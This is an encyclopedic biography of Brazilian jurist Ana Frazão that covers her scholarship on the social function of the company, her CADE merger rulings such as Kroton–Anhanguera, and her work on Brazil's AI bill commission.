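# Ana Frazão: Brazilian law professor and former competition commissioner

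## Legal education and early academic career, to 2012

Ana Frazão is a Brazilian jurist who teaches civil and commercial law at the University of Brasília (UnB), a federal public university. She was a commissioner of CADE, the Brazilian competition authority, from 2012 to 2015. She also has a law firm in Brasília, Ana Frazão Advogados, which the lawyer-ranking guide Chambers lists for its competition work. Her career is of interest mainly because she has worked on the same subject, economic power, as a scholar, a public official and a practising lawyer. In each role she has dealt with who holds that power, whom it affects, and when the law should make its holders answer for it.

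CADE (Conselho Administrativo de Defesa Econômica) reviews mergers and punishes conduct that harms competition. It does not regulate prices or handle the criminal side of the conduct it investigates, according to a committee record in the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023). JOTA, which publishes a column by Frazão, is a Brazilian news site on law, courts and public policy.

Her full name is Ana de Oliveira Frazão Vieira de Mello. Official records from 2012 list her as Ana de Oliveira Frazão, and she publishes as Ana Frazão.

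### Training and the law faculty

Frazão took a master's degree in law and state at UnB and a doctorate in commercial law at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo (PUC-SP), according to the short biography printed with the interview in Silva, Meier and colleagues' *Entrevista com a Professora Ana Frazão sobre Parâmetros Éticos e Jurídicos* (2026). At PUC-SP she studied under Fábio Ulhoa Coelho, a commercial law professor who led the drafting of a bill for a new Brazilian Commercial Code. Frazão, Castro and Campinho's *Direito Empresarial e suas Interfaces* is a later collection in his honour.

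By May 2012 she was director of UnB's law faculty, according to the transcript of a public hearing in Brazil's lower house, Câmara dos Deputados' *Comissão Especial* (2012). At the hearing, the deputy Paes Landim said that she now held the post he had once held, and that she sat on the commission of jurists advising the deputies on the Commercial Code bill.

She had a similar role at the first Jornada de Direito Comercial, a meeting where lawyers debated short statements on how to interpret commercial legislation. According to *I Jornada de Direito Comercial* (2019), 172 jurists, including judges, prosecutors, professors and practising lawyers, took part and put forward 250 proposals. Frazão coordinated the committee on company law, and Ulhoa Coelho the one on business obligations, contracts and credit instruments.

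### The social function of the company

Her main book from these years is *Função Social da Empresa*, which the Rio de Janeiro publisher Renovar released in 2011. Its practical point, given in the subtitle, is the doctrine's consequences for the civil liability of the people who control and manage corporations. Frazão (2018) restated the argument in an entry of the same title for PUC-SP's legal encyclopedia, citing the book on most points.

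The doctrine grew out of an older debate about property. Nineteenth-century liberal law treated an owner's rights as close to absolute. The French philosopher Auguste Comte wanted to keep private property but treat owning it as a function that a few people perform for everyone, and sociologists and Catholic social thinkers took the idea further. Lawyers later applied it to contracts and then to companies. In a large company, however, the people who own the shares may not be the people who run the business, so Frazão attaches the duty to the power to organise and control the business, and not only to ownership of its assets. The Brazilian jurist Fábio Konder Comparato had made a similar argument in an earlier essay, *Função Social da Propriedade dos Bens de Produção*, which went from property to the power of control and then to the social duties of a company's controller.

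Brazilian courts were meanwhile reaching a related conclusion in a different way. The Commercial Code of 1850 let a single partner dissolve a partnership that had no fixed term, and Forgioni (2025), in *Disfunções da Função Social da Empresa*, traced how the courts limited that right. In 1946 the Supreme Federal Court accepted that the right existed but held that a partner could not use it abusively or in bad faith. In 1951 a São Paulo court refused to let one partner liquidate a limited company against the wishes of the majority. Judges came to prefer that the unhappy partner leave with a payout and the business carry on. They were protecting the business as something with a value apart from what any one owner wanted.

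The 1988 constitution is the legal basis for Frazão's version of the company's social function. Article 170 founds the economic order on human work and free enterprise, and lists principles that include private property, the social function of property, free competition, consumer protection, the environment and full employment. Frazão derives the social function of the company, which the list does not name, from how these principles fit together. The 1976 corporations statute is more direct. Its article 154 requires directors to pursue the company's interest while meeting the demands of the public good and of the company's social function. Article 116 gives controlling shareholders duties to the company's workers, its other shareholders and the community in which it operates.

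Company lawyers have long disagreed about what "the company's interest" means. Contractualists identify it with the interest of the shareholders, while institutionalists think a company has purposes beyond the shareholders' interest. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman, two American scholars, argued in "The End of History for Corporate Law" that the contractualists had more or less won, and that managers should work for shareholders while contracts and regulation protect everybody else. Frazão rejects this, especially for companies that sell shares to the public, because she thinks managers must also weigh the interests of workers, consumers, public authorities and the community.

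Her account is much more moderate than the doctrine's name might suggest. She puts the interest of the business before that of any single group, including workers, rather than simply reversing the ranking. She also holds that the business must stay private and aim at profit, because it cannot serve anyone else's interest if it cannot survive profitably.

### What controllers and directors owe, and when they pay

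In civil-law countries such as Brazil, the typical conflict inside a company is between a controlling shareholder and minority shareholders, while in the United States and Britain it is more often between shareholders and managers. Frazão therefore treats controlling shareholders and directors together for most purposes and widens the duties both already had.

The duty of loyalty forbids them to put their own interests, or a third party's, above the company's. A controller who breaks it must compensate for any damage and hand back the improper gain. The duty of diligence requires them at least to inform themselves before deciding. In the 2018 entry, Frazão adds that a careful manager also organises the business to comply with competition and anti-corruption law.

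The social function widens the range of people these duties protect. Managers have to gather information on how a decision will affect workers, consumers and others, and they become something like arbiters between the groups. They may still aim for profit, but they should avoid unnecessary or disproportionate harm, which sometimes means giving up a course of action that would have been profitable for shareholders.

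Breaching these duties or abusing a right can lead to civil liability. Abuse of a right is the harder case because the person appears to be acting lawfully. For example, a shareholder has a right to vote, but a vote cast to damage the company is abusive under article 115 of the corporations statute, and the shareholder can be liable even if their side lost the vote. Frazão wants courts to judge such conduct against objective legal standards instead of searching for a bad motive.

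She cites a 2007 decision on abuse of control by the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for questions of federal statute. The court held that a claimant must prove damage, though the court can set the amount later, but need not prove that the controller meant to cause harm. The court also read the statute's list of abuses as examples, so judges and the securities regulator may add others.

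Unlike a director, who holds an office and has to vote, a controller exercises a right and may decline to vote, even as a way of giving up control. Frazão therefore accepts liability for an omission only where there was a legal duty to act. She also limits what courts can review, because managers must follow a proper decision-making process but do not guarantee the result. Under the business judgment rule, a doctrine from American law, a judge presumes that managers acted in good faith and on adequate information, and does not review the merits unless there is something like fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest.

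Frazão uses a case on the 2005 insolvency statute to show that the doctrine requires a balance and does not favour a particular group. Under the statute, whoever buys a business in a court-ordered sale does not take on its debts to workers. The part of a worker's claim above 150 minimum wages loses its priority and ranks with ordinary unsecured debts. Opponents challenged both rules as unconstitutional, but the Supreme Federal Court upheld them in 2009, reasoning that the statute served the social function of the company and preserved jobs as far as possible. Workers with large claims lost money so that the business and its jobs had a better chance of surviving.

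### The charge of vagueness

The doctrine of social function can count for workers in one case and against them in the next, so it is easy to criticize as vague. Orlando Gomes, a Brazilian civil-law scholar whom Frazão quotes, wrote that jurists had taken up the phrase "social function" without caution, although it was imprecise and hard to turn into a legal concept. In practice, if a director has to serve shareholders, employees, customers and the local community at once, the director could defend almost any decision and a judge could find fault with it.

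Frazão concedes much of this but answers that the social function creates no general duty to redistribute a company's profits or assets. If it did, she argues, managers would face an impossible task. Uncertainty about the extent of their duties would raise costs and therefore prices. Managers would have more discretion and so be less accountable, judges would start reviewing ordinary business decisions, and investors might leave. She concludes that redistribution needs a specific statute with clear obligations, and that managers should not be personally liable for failing to meet an overly broad clause.

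Frazão otherwise relies on more modest provisions of the corporations statute, which lets a board approve reasonable donations for the benefit of employees or the community. The statute also lets a company reserve board seats for workers' representatives, though she calls the legislation on this timid because it leaves the choice to the company.

This answer works better for spending than for harm. On Frazão's account, nobody can sue because a company failed to share its profits with the town. But directors must still avoid "disproportionate" harm to the town, and no statute defines what counts as disproportionate. Frazão also allows courts to use the general clauses to help decide whether a manager was at fault, which is in slight tension with her warning against liability under broad clauses. The business judgment rule reduces the risk. So the objection seems to hold, but in a more limited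 form than Gomes had in mind.

Later insolvency cases give the critics more evidence. Forgioni, who heads the commercial law department at the University of São Paulo, argues that Brazilian law adopted the doctrine uncritically and that courts often use it as rhetoric to keep hopeless companies in business. The costs then fall on suppliers and lenders who never agreed to bear them, and on competitors who pay their own debts. She does not direct this criticism at Frazão, whose condition that a business must be able to survive profitably is consistent with it. But the cases Forgioni cites show how broadly courts can interpret "social function". A panel of the Superior Court of Justice overturned a state court that had used the social function to excuse a company from producing tax clearance certificates before its recovery plan took effect. In another case, the Superior Court itself excused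 a company from that requirement, citing the social function as a reason. Congress's 2020 reform of the insolvency statute may partly explain the difference.

### The Commercial Code hearing of 2012

Frazão addressed the vagueness question publicly at the hearing of 16 May 2012. Larissa Mendes, a law student, had sent in questions asking whether the principles in the proposed Commercial Code could make a negotiated clause void, and whether the bill set any limits on the meaning of the social function. Frazão answered yes to both. She said that principles are legal norms, so a clause that violates one is unlawful and a court can strike it down. She granted that principles are somewhat general and vague, but thought article 7 of the bill was an important step towards defining the social function. Under that article, a company would fulfil its social function by generating jobs, taxes and wealth,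 contributing to the development of its community, protecting the environment and respecting consumers' rights, while strictly obeying the law.

The list helps, but it doesn't cover what a director should do when its items conflict, such as when the factory that provides the jobs also pollutes the river. The list also wasn't settled, since the deputy Severino Ninho told the hearing that he had proposed an amendment to add the distribution of profits to workers. Frazão leaves redistribution to the legislature, so in her scheme a statute is at least the right place for such a rule.

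Her prepared talk that day was about limited liability, the rule that a company's owners normally lose only what they put in. She defended the rule as a protection for investment, and pointed out that it shifts part of the business risk onto creditors. Banks and other large creditors can protect themselves by demanding extra guarantees. Workers, consumers and small suppliers usually can't, and neither can people injured by a company they never chose to deal with. She said that Brazilian law had done little for these weaker creditors, and that courts had filled the gap by setting aside the company's separate legal personality and making the owners pay from their own property, in some fields as soon as the company could not pay.

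She thought this went too far and made the law unpredictable, and that a recent reform had created a new oddity. A business with a single owner could now get limited liability, but only with a minimum capital of 100 minimum wages. An ordinary limited company had no such minimum, so an entrepreneur could avoid the requirement by giving a friend or relative a tiny share. People had been setting up sham companies of this sort for years. The Câmara dos Deputados recorded no ready-made solution from her, but she asked the deputies to use the new code to balance the protection of investors against that of creditors. After the hearing, the Senado Federal listed her among the speakers at a session on the bill's treatment of the social function of the company.

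## Commissioner at Brazil's competition authority, 2012 to 2015

President Dilma Rousseff nominated Frazão to CADE's Tribunal in Message 39 of 2012, for a three-year term in the seat of Olavo Zago Chinaglia. The Senate's economic affairs committee approved her on 13 June 2012 by 21 votes to none, according to Senado Federal's *Resultado da 31ª Reunião Extraordinária da CAE* (2012).

The Tribunal has six commissioners and a president. The full Senate must approve a nominee before Brazil's President can make the appointment (Lima, 2024, *Está faltando competição no CADE*). Nominees commonly present themselves to senators beforehand, so the process is political as well as technical. Frazão served as a commissioner from 16 August 2012 to 15 August 2015.

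Lima counts only five women among the 23 people who had sat on the Tribunal under the current competition law by September 2023. Frazão was the first, and by Lima's dates she was the only woman there until July 2015. The post is full-time, so a lawyer who takes it has to give up private practice. It is also fairly secure, since by law a commissioner can lose it only through a Senate decision requested by the President, or for reasons such as a criminal conviction or repeated absence from meetings.

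### A law that made companies wait

Brazil's current competition law, Law 12.529 of 2011, took effect shortly before her term began. Until then, companies could complete a merger first and have CADE review it afterwards. By then they might have combined their staff and shared their plans, which made a rejection hard to enforce. The new law requires companies above a certain size to notify CADE and wait for its approval before merging. CADE has 240 days to decide, and the Tribunal can add 90 more if it gives reasons. Companies that don't wait risk a fine of between R$60,000 and R$60 million, and CADE can annul the deal.

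The government also raised the size threshold, because the old one of R$400 million had been in place since 2000 and brought in many trivial cases. CADE's president told senators at a hearing that companies had notified 680 to 690 mergers a year in 2010 and 2011. He expected the new criteria to cut the number by 50% to 60%. The General Superintendence now clears simple cases itself and sends contested ones to the Tribunal, which assigns each to a reporting commissioner, usually by lot.

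### Closing a deal too early

Frazão was reporting commissioner in the case that first tested the waiting rule. OGX, a Brazilian oil company, had agreed to buy the 40% share that Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, held in a block of the Santos Basin. The price was $270 million, according to PYMNTS's *Brazil CADE launches review of 2012 oil sell off*. OGX denied wrongdoing on the grounds that the sale still needed clearance from the oil regulator.

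According to *Cade Decides First Gun Jumping Case*, a note by the law firm Levy & Salomão, CADE's officials found that the contract did not make completion conditional on CADE's approval. ("Gun jumping" means closing a deal before clearance.) They also found that OGX had attended meetings of the consortium that held the concession and taken part in its decisions as though it were already a partner, and that the two companies had exchanged commercially sensitive information that the deal did not require.

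The Tribunal could have annulled the purchase, but Frazão voted against it, citing "the extraordinary circumstances", CADE reported at the time. The deal did not harm competition, and the block had not started operating, so the early closing consisted only of administrative acts. She also found that until April 2013 the oil regulator's rules had not clearly required companies to submit this kind of deal to CADE. On 28 August 2013 OGX settled for R$3 million, which went to a federal fund for consumer, environmental and heritage projects.

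In its decision, CADE said that closing a merger before approval is always a serious violation, even when the deal raises no competition concerns, because it puts the whole system of prior review at risk. The payment was small for a serious violation, at 5% of the maximum fine and about 0.5% of the purchase price. The unclear oil rules gave OGX a reasonable excuse, but a large company could have concluded from the amount that it could afford to close early.

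In a later case, Goiás Verde bought the factories and brands of Brasfrigo, a maker of canned vegetables, without CADE's approval. The companies then agreed to keep the purchase reversible while CADE reviewed it, but they failed to keep all the acquired assets in production. PYMNTS's *Brazil Brasfrigo and Goias Verde to pay 3 million for gun jumping* reported that the penalty was R$3 million and that Frazão criticised the failure to notify. OGX's penalty was the same, although its case involved a few consortium meetings, which are easier to undo than idle factories.

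Levy & Salomão pointed out in 2013 that CADE gave companies no explicit guidance on what counted as closing early. CADE later produced guidelines that list risky activities and ways to reduce the risk. CADE (2021) names Frazão as one of the text's three reviewers.

### The Kroton and Anhanguera merger

Her most important case was the merger of Kroton and Anhanguera, two large for-profit university companies, which agreed to merge in April 2013. Koike (2013) reported in the business newspaper Valor that together they had about 450,000 distance-learning students, some 45% of that market. Carlos Monteiro, an education consultant, told Koike that CADE would probably make the companies sell distance-learning operations.

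Distance learners rose from 0.18% of Brazilian undergraduates in 2001 to 17% in 2014, according to CADE's *Atos de concentração no mercado de prestação de serviços de ensino superior* (2016), a study of the 62 education mergers CADE had handled by the end of 2015. Their fees were 30% to 50% lower than those on campus. They were older than campus students, and more of them were poor. About 43% came from families earning less than three minimum wages, compared with 23% of campus students. A price rise would therefore have affected people with few other ways to get a degree.

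The General Superintendence published its opinion on 4 December 2013. It found problems in campus courses in three cities and in distance courses in more than 50, and warned of higher prices and lower quality if the Tribunal imposed no conditions, according to CADE. The case then went to Frazão by lot, according to CADE's minutes.

She soon asked for the extra 90 days. The official notice, which CADE published on 20 December 2013, dates the extension order 18 November but also refers to the Superintendence's report from early December. The order can't be older than the report that prompted it, so "November" is almost certainly a mistake for December. The extension gave the Tribunal until June 2014, and Frazão said she would use the time to work out remedies.

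### Where distance learning competes

A competition authority has to decide which services compete with each other, and over what area, before it can work out a merged company's market share. CADE already treated each undergraduate degree course as a separate market, since a law student would not normally switch to nursing if law fees went up. Frazão followed this approach, but the geographic area of each market was more difficult to define.

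For campus courses, she accepted the Superintendence's suggestion to use the municipality. CADE had previously used students' home addresses to estimate the distance from which each institution drew students, which would have required more than a thousand estimates here. In past cases that distance had never exceeded 25 kilometres, roughly the size of most of the municipalities involved, and the Superintendence added neighbouring municipalities where the cities ran together. The Superintendence used the same method in the education mergers it cleared over the following year and a half.

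For distance courses, Frazão departed from a September 2012 precedent in which another commissioner, Marcos Paulo Veríssimo, had defined the market as national. He reasoned that students spent little time in a classroom and that an institution could open a new local support centre fairly easily. Frazão agreed that much of the competition was national, because the education ministry authorises courses for the whole country, students everywhere get the same teachers and materials, and institutions advertise nationally.

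But she thought undergraduates also chose locally. They have to go to a support centre for exams, laboratory work and final project defences, and some institutions expect them there one or two days a week. Most students live in the same municipality as their centre, and some depend on it for a computer or fast internet. The ministry must also inspect and approve new centres. She therefore defined the market as both national and municipal. She kept the national definition for postgraduate distance courses, which don't need accredited local centres.

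The companies had argued for municipal markets alone, but Frazão wanted to consider the national level as well. In 2011 Unopar, Kroton's distance-learning university, operated in 379 municipalities and was the largest provider in 250 of them and the second largest in another 59. Anhanguera was first or second in more than 60% of the municipalities where it operated. National totals would not have shown how many towns depended on one or both of them. Frazão attributed their success in so many towns to their national size, a cause that purely local figures would have missed.

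She also had to choose the market share at which a merger would raise concerns. Brazilian law presumes that a company with 20% of a market is dominant. Eduardo Pontual Ribeiro, whom the Senate committee had approved on the same day as Frazão, had used 35% in earlier education cases because mergers up to that level had done no visible harm. Frazão used 30%. A 20% threshold would have brought in many more courses.

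### Why new rivals would struggle

A high market share matters less if other institutions can easily enter. CADE had usually assumed they could, because the ministry took less than two years to approve a new institution or course and demand was growing fast. Frazão found that this no longer held for distance learning. The ministry had become stricter to improve quality, and as a side effect it protected companies that already had large networks of approved centres.

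She identified two other barriers, scale and brand. A company can broadcast the same lesson to hundreds of centres, so each additional student costs it less. On brand, the companies replied that marketing spending was simply a business decision and couldn't count as a barrier. Frazão answered with an argument from Herbert Hovenkamp, an American antitrust scholar, that the effects of advertising build up over the years, so a newcomer starts well behind and can't recover what it spent on advertising if it fails.

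Her office had asked CADE's economists on 6 March 2014 to check the companies' pricing studies and the savings they claimed from merging. Fazio, Baldez and colleagues (2014), in *Nota Técnica n.º 06/2014/DEE*, also examined brand and potential competition on their own initiative, and Frazão adopted their conclusions on both. Potential competition is the pressure on a company from a rival that might enter its market. If Anhanguera was the obvious company to open a centre in a town where Kroton led, the merger would remove that threat even though the two did not yet compete there.

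The claimed savings did not justify the merger. CADE accepts this defence only if the companies need the merger to achieve the savings and will pass some of them on to consumers. Better management fails the first condition because a company can improve its management without merging. Spreading teachers' hours over more students is a more convincing saving, but the Tribunal held that students would benefit only if enough competition remained to push fees down. According to CADE's study, such claims failed the test in all five education mergers in which CADE examined them.

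### The negotiated remedies

On 14 May 2014 the Tribunal approved the merger on conditions CADE had negotiated with the companies. CADE announced the same day that the list of problems now covered 171 courses in 55 cities.

The main condition was that Kroton sell Uniasselvi, a distance-learning institution, to a buyer that could compete nationally. According to Frazão, this dealt with most of the concerns in 12 of the 55 cities. The Tribunal had approved Kroton's purchase of Uniasselvi without restrictions in December 2012, when Frazão was already a member, 17 months before it required the sale.

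In the other 43 cities the agreement limited enrolment. On each problem course, the company with the larger share had to stop offering places, and the smaller one could not increase its enrolment. In towns where only one company was present but the other had asked the ministry for permission to enter, only one of them could offer the courses that worried CADE most. To deal with the campus courses, the companies also had to sell operations in Rondonópolis and Cuiabá, both in the state of Mato Grosso.

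The last condition, on quality, required the companies to raise the share of their distance-learning teachers with a master's degree or doctorate to 80% and to provide more teaching materials. Brazilian law requires only a third of a university's teachers to have one of these degrees. The condition is unusual for a competition authority because it doesn't make the market more competitive, but it gives students some protection against a company that might otherwise save money by teaching them worse.

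Frazão said the negotiated solution was "the key element" that made an alternative to difficult structural remedies possible. Those remedies were difficult largely because higher education institutions may not transfer single courses to each other. The problem in a given city might be one course, such as accounting, but a company can only sell a whole institution. CADE therefore had to choose between very large sales and limits on behaviour, and the limits were easier to obtain with the companies' consent. According to the CADE study, such agreements also make a court challenge less likely.

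The enrolment limits are the weakest part of the package. Companies with market power are usually criticised for selling less and charging more, but CADE ordered these companies to sell less so that rivals could grow. That can work where other institutions have empty places, but otherwise it leaves students with fewer options, and Frazão's own analysis had described how slowly new centres opened. This objection would apply to 43 of the 55 cities, though a sale large enough to fix the problem in all of them might have undone most of the merger.

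### The 2014 vote and the Estácio case

Kroton later tried to buy Estácio, another large education company. CADE's economists began their analysis of that deal with Frazão's definition of distance learning as a municipal and national market. CADE (2017) also quotes her vote, in which she argued that large institutions spend less on marketing to attract each student, so small ones have to commit a much larger share of their revenue to keep up.

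The figures in the economists' note support her argument only partly. In 2013 Kroton had about 519,000 students and spent R$235 on marketing for each of them, in 2015 prices, while Estácio had about 316,000 students and spent R$316, which fits her argument. But Anhanguera had 442,000 students and spent R$830 on each. Estácio also classified these costs differently from the other two. All three companies are large, so the comparison can't show how small institutions fare.

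According to the note, Kroton's average fee for distance students fell by 14% after inflation between 2014, the year of the merger, and 2015, while Estácio's fell by almost 24%. So the merger did not lead to an obvious price rise. However, both companies were moving into cheaper, fully online courses, which would have lowered the average anyway, and nobody can observe what Kroton would have charged if it had still been competing with Anhanguera.

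The Tribunal blocked the Estácio purchase on 28 June 2017. According to CADE, Kroton already had 37% of distance learning and would have reached 46%, and the deal also raised problems for campus courses in eight cities. The reporting commissioner, Cristiane Alkmin Schmidt, rejected the companies' proposed agreement but would have approved the deal on harsher terms. She wanted Kroton to sell the Anhanguera brand and all of Uniderp, another of its institutions, and to make no acquisitions for five years. The president and the other four commissioners who voted thought even this was not enough.

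Frazão's analysis therefore held up better than her preferred solution. In 2014 the Tribunal allowed a merger that created a company with a very large share of distance learning, in exchange for one big sale and limits on the company's behaviour. In 2017 it rejected a tougher package for the same company. This doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong, because adding Estácio would have reduced competition further, and Kroton's 37% was lower than the 45% that Koike had reported for the two companies in 2013, if the two estimates are comparable. But Kroton's size in 2017 was partly a result of the merger that Frazão and her colleagues had approved.

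CADE's president in 2017, Alexandre Barreto de Souza, said merging companies should propose effective remedies themselves. He listed the companies' "social role" among the principles that required this. That idea is close to the doctrine Frazão had written about before she joined CADE.

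## University research group, public advisory work and law practice since 2015

Since leaving CADE, Frazão has taught at UnB, led a research group in its law faculty and run a law firm that often acts in cases before CADE. In 2022 she sat on the commission of jurists that wrote the first version of Brazil's main AI bill.

### The research group GECEM

The research group is GECEM, the Grupo de Estudos Constituição, Empresa e Mercado (study group on constitution, company and market). It belongs to the law faculty's centre on law and regulation. According to GECEM, it is listed through UnB's postgraduate law programme in the research group directory of the CNPq, Brazil's federal research council.

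GECEM has three lines of research: the law's role in shaping and regulating companies and markets; economic power and business activity, including how companies organise themselves; and companies' relationship with technology and communication. The third is a newer subject for Frazão, whose 2011 book dealt with the duties of shareholders and directors.

The group's founding date is unclear. Its home page gives 2012, the year Frazão joined CADE, but GECEM's *Activities*, a web page of meeting notices, announces an "inaugural meeting" for 3 March 2017. Neither page explains the difference, though both dates could be right. Brazilian universities often call the first class of a term "inaugural", and the academic year starts around early March, so the notice may only mean the first meeting of 2017. The group may also have existed mainly on paper until Frazão left CADE.

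The meetings are open to the public and, according to the site, take place twice a month, on Thursdays before lunch. People from outside UnB can become regular members by emailing an address in Frazão's name.

Much of the group's work comes out of her teaching. In the first half of 2016 she taught a course called Legal Architecture of Markets to master's and doctoral students. Their research became a 2017 e-book, *Constituição, Empresa e Mercado*, by Frazão and 15 others. According to GECEM's *Publications*, they organised the book around the group's three lines of research. Frazão offered the course again in the first half of 2017.

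On 16 November 2017 two participants, Heloisa Bettiol and Nina Coelho, led a discussion of big data and its effects on competition analysis. According to the notice, the subject also concerned consumer protection and privacy law. Competition authorities mostly look at prices and market shares, which are of limited use when a service is free and users provide personal data in exchange. Brazil had no general data protection law until Congress passed the LGPD in 2018.

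The last meeting listed on the site was scheduled for 11 March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, to discuss a working paper by Frazão and Angelo Prata de Carvalho, one of the e-book's authors. The group may have stopped meeting then or only stopped updating the page, and there is no good evidence that it is active in 2026. Frazão continued to supervise postgraduate research.

### A student's criticism of CADE

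Frazão supervised Penereiro's master's dissertation, *Condutas anticompetitivas e a crescente concentração de mercado autorizada pelo CADE* (2022). If CADE reviews mergers well, there should be less abuse for it to punish later. Penereiro examined whether the companies that CADE investigates for abuse are ones whose mergers it had approved, and whether it goes on approving mergers by companies it has already investigated.

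Penereiro, who had worked at CADE, reviewed 947 mergers and 371 conduct proceedings from 30 May 2012, when the current competition law took effect, to the end of 2020. She left out cartels and looked at abuse by single companies. For mergers, she concentrated on vertical ones, between companies at different stages of the same supply chain, and conglomerate ones, between companies in different markets.

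She answered yes to both questions. She found companies with approved mergers and later investigations in rail transport, fuel and energy, seeds, telecommunications, natural gas, pipes, airline loyalty programmes, software and cash transport. She concluded that CADE's methods and biases made it too permissive, and that it should intervene more when companies are building up economic power.

This doesn't show that the mergers caused the abuse. Large companies often buy other businesses and also attract more complaints, so there would be some overlap even if every merger had been harmless. An investigation also doesn't prove that a company broke the law. Penereiro partly addressed these problems by separating out the cases with no apparent link between the merger and the conduct, those where she couldn't tell, and those where years had passed or CADE had dropped the investigation. Her evidence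 on timing is harder to dismiss, because CADE approved some mergers while it was still investigating the same company or after the company had signed a settlement over its conduct.

Penereiro's data cover all three years of Frazão's term, so Frazão was supervising a critique of an authority whose decisions she had helped to make. However, the dissertation does not examine Frazão's most important case, the merger of Kroton and Anhanguera, because Penereiro did not study mergers between direct competitors.

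### The Senate's commission on AI

Frazão was a member of the commission of jurists that the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, created on 17 February 2022 to help draft a single text that could replace three existing AI bills, according to Senado Federal (2022). One of the three, Bill 21 of 2020, had already passed the Chamber of Deputies. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur.

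The commission had 18 members and an initial term of 120 days. At the opening meeting on 30 March, each member had about three minutes to speak. Frazão said that they probably agreed on the principles and aims of regulation but not on how to achieve them, because regulating AI means managing trade-offs. She said she already had opinions, as she assumed everyone there did, and that the commission needed to hear from the public. The minutes, Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), also record that another member, Victor Marcel Pinheiro, used her remark about trade-offs to argue that the commission shouldn't lose sight of the political side of a technical subject.

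Her largest recorded part in the work was chairing an online hearing on 29 April 2022. The hearing covered how to grade the risks of AI, which risks are unacceptable, and the precautionary principle, under which a government may act against a serious danger before the scientific evidence is conclusive. Frazão opened by describing a dilemma in which a legislature that regulates early doesn't have enough information, but if it waits to learn more, the technology may have already done irreversible damage and be very difficult to control. She noted that some people think the precautionary principle leads to irrational decisions, while others consider it compatible with evidence-based regulation.

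The sharpest disagreement among her guests was over facial recognition. João Paulo Cândia Veiga, from an AI research centre in São Paulo, opposed a ban, though he would ban software that estimates for a judge whether a defendant will reoffend. He cited police cameras, saying thefts and robberies had fallen after their introduction. André Lucas Fernandes, from a law and technology institute in Recife, replied that cameras on officers' vests are different because they restrain the officers, while citywide facial recognition monitors everyone. Heloisa Estellita, of the Fundação Getúlio Vargas in São Paulo, compared the technology to a medicine that kills people with a certain gene. She said nobody would distribute it in a country where half the population had the gene, and that Brazil shouldn't use facial recognition that fails on black and mixed-race people until someone fixes it.

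Another guest, Maria Cecília Oliveira Gomes of Data Privacy Brasil, wanted case studies of each sector before anyone sorted AI systems into risk categories. She argued that the categories would otherwise be based only on debate. In the Senado Federal transcript, Frazão, as chair, mostly keeps time and asks questions.

She also remotely attended a hearing on civil liability on 13 May, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). At the hearing, the civil-law professor Anderson Schreiber criticised a general preference for fault-based liability, which requires a victim to show that the developer or user of a system did something wrong. He also thought it a mistake to choose one rule for every use of AI, since the uses and their dangers vary so much.

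### From the draft to Bill 2338

The commission approved its final report unanimously on 1 December 2022, about eight months after it began. It had heard more than 50 specialists and received over 100 written contributions. The draft had three main parts:

- **Rights.** Anyone affected by an AI system would have rights such as an explanation of its decision and a chance to contest it, whatever the system's level of risk.
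- **Levels of risk.** The draft banned a few uses outright, including a universal "social score" that public authorities give people for their behaviour. It put others, such as credit scoring, hiring and medical diagnosis, in a high-risk category.
- **Governance.** Companies and public bodies would have to meet requirements for transparency, and high-risk systems would also need testing, documentation and measures against discrimination.

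Under the liability rules the commission chose, suppliers and operators of high-risk systems would pay for damage even without fault. For other systems, the law would presume fault, and the company would have to prove otherwise. Consumers would keep the stronger protection they already had under the consumer code.

The draft took a middle position on facial recognition, allowing the police to use it in real time only if a specific federal law permitted it and set conditions. The draft listed the high-risk uses without the prior case studies Oliveira Gomes had wanted, but a public authority would be able to update the list. Precaution, the other subject of Frazão's hearing, became one of the draft's general principles.

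None of these provisions can be credited to her individually. Five subgroups wrote the chapters, and she did not coordinate any of them. Mendes thanked her and six other members for taking a very active part in the discussions and drafting, according to Senado Federal. He also called the report a collective work.

The vote may have been unanimous partly because of what the commission left out. Juliano Maranhão, a member, said it had focused on the relations between suppliers, operators, users and the people affected, and had left AI's effects on employment and the environment for later laws. At Frazão's hearing, the researcher Priscila Lauande Rodrigues had asked for specific legislation on the risks to workers, such as constant monitoring and management by algorithm. The draft covered software that selects job candidates, but did not include the broader legislation she wanted.

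Pacheco then sponsored a new bill, Bill 2338 of 2023. According to RedeGN, a regional news site, it reflected the commission's views and drew heavily on the European Union's AI Act. The commission's records support the claim of European influence. On the first day, Cueva cited subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable groups as examples from the European proposal, and the jurists' draft banned three uses, including these two.

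The bill has changed since the jurists submitted it. In August 2023 the Senate created a temporary committee to examine it and related bills, according to the report by the committee's rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes. The government and the opposition disagreed over passages that required AI systems to respect the integrity of information and combat disinformation. Gomes removed some passages, and the committee approved the bill on 5 December 2024 after a deal between the two sides, Brasil de Fato reported. The full Senate passed it the same month. Correio Braziliense's *Marco legal da inteligência artificial busca estabelecer regras para a tecnologia* (2025) also dates the Senate's approval to 2024. A special committee of the Chamber of Deputies held its own hearings in 2025. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) studied them to see who spoke and whether they raised issues that the Senate hadn't.

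### The law firm

Frazão founded her firm, a small specialist practice. According to Chambers, large companies often hire it for legal opinions, advice, and cases before CADE and the courts. Writing legal opinions is common work for Brazilian law professors. A party to a dispute pays a respected scholar for an opinion on a point of law and submits it to the court or authority.

The firm represented Banco Santander in a CADE investigation of Brazil's five largest banks over payment methods. CADE was looking into exclusive deals and tying, where a company makes customers take one product to get another. Legal 500, another directory, also lists cartel cases and leniency agreements among the firm's work. In a leniency agreement, a company confesses and cooperates in return for lighter treatment. Outside competition law, the firm advises energy, telecommunications and shipping companies on regulation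 and contracts. Prata de Carvalho, Frazão's co-author at GECEM, is part of the team.

Chambers' *Ana Frazão Advogados* (2026) ranks the firm in Band 5 for competition law in Brazil and Frazão in Band 4 (Band 1 is the highest). Both directories quote clients praising her, though client comments in such guides are usually positive.

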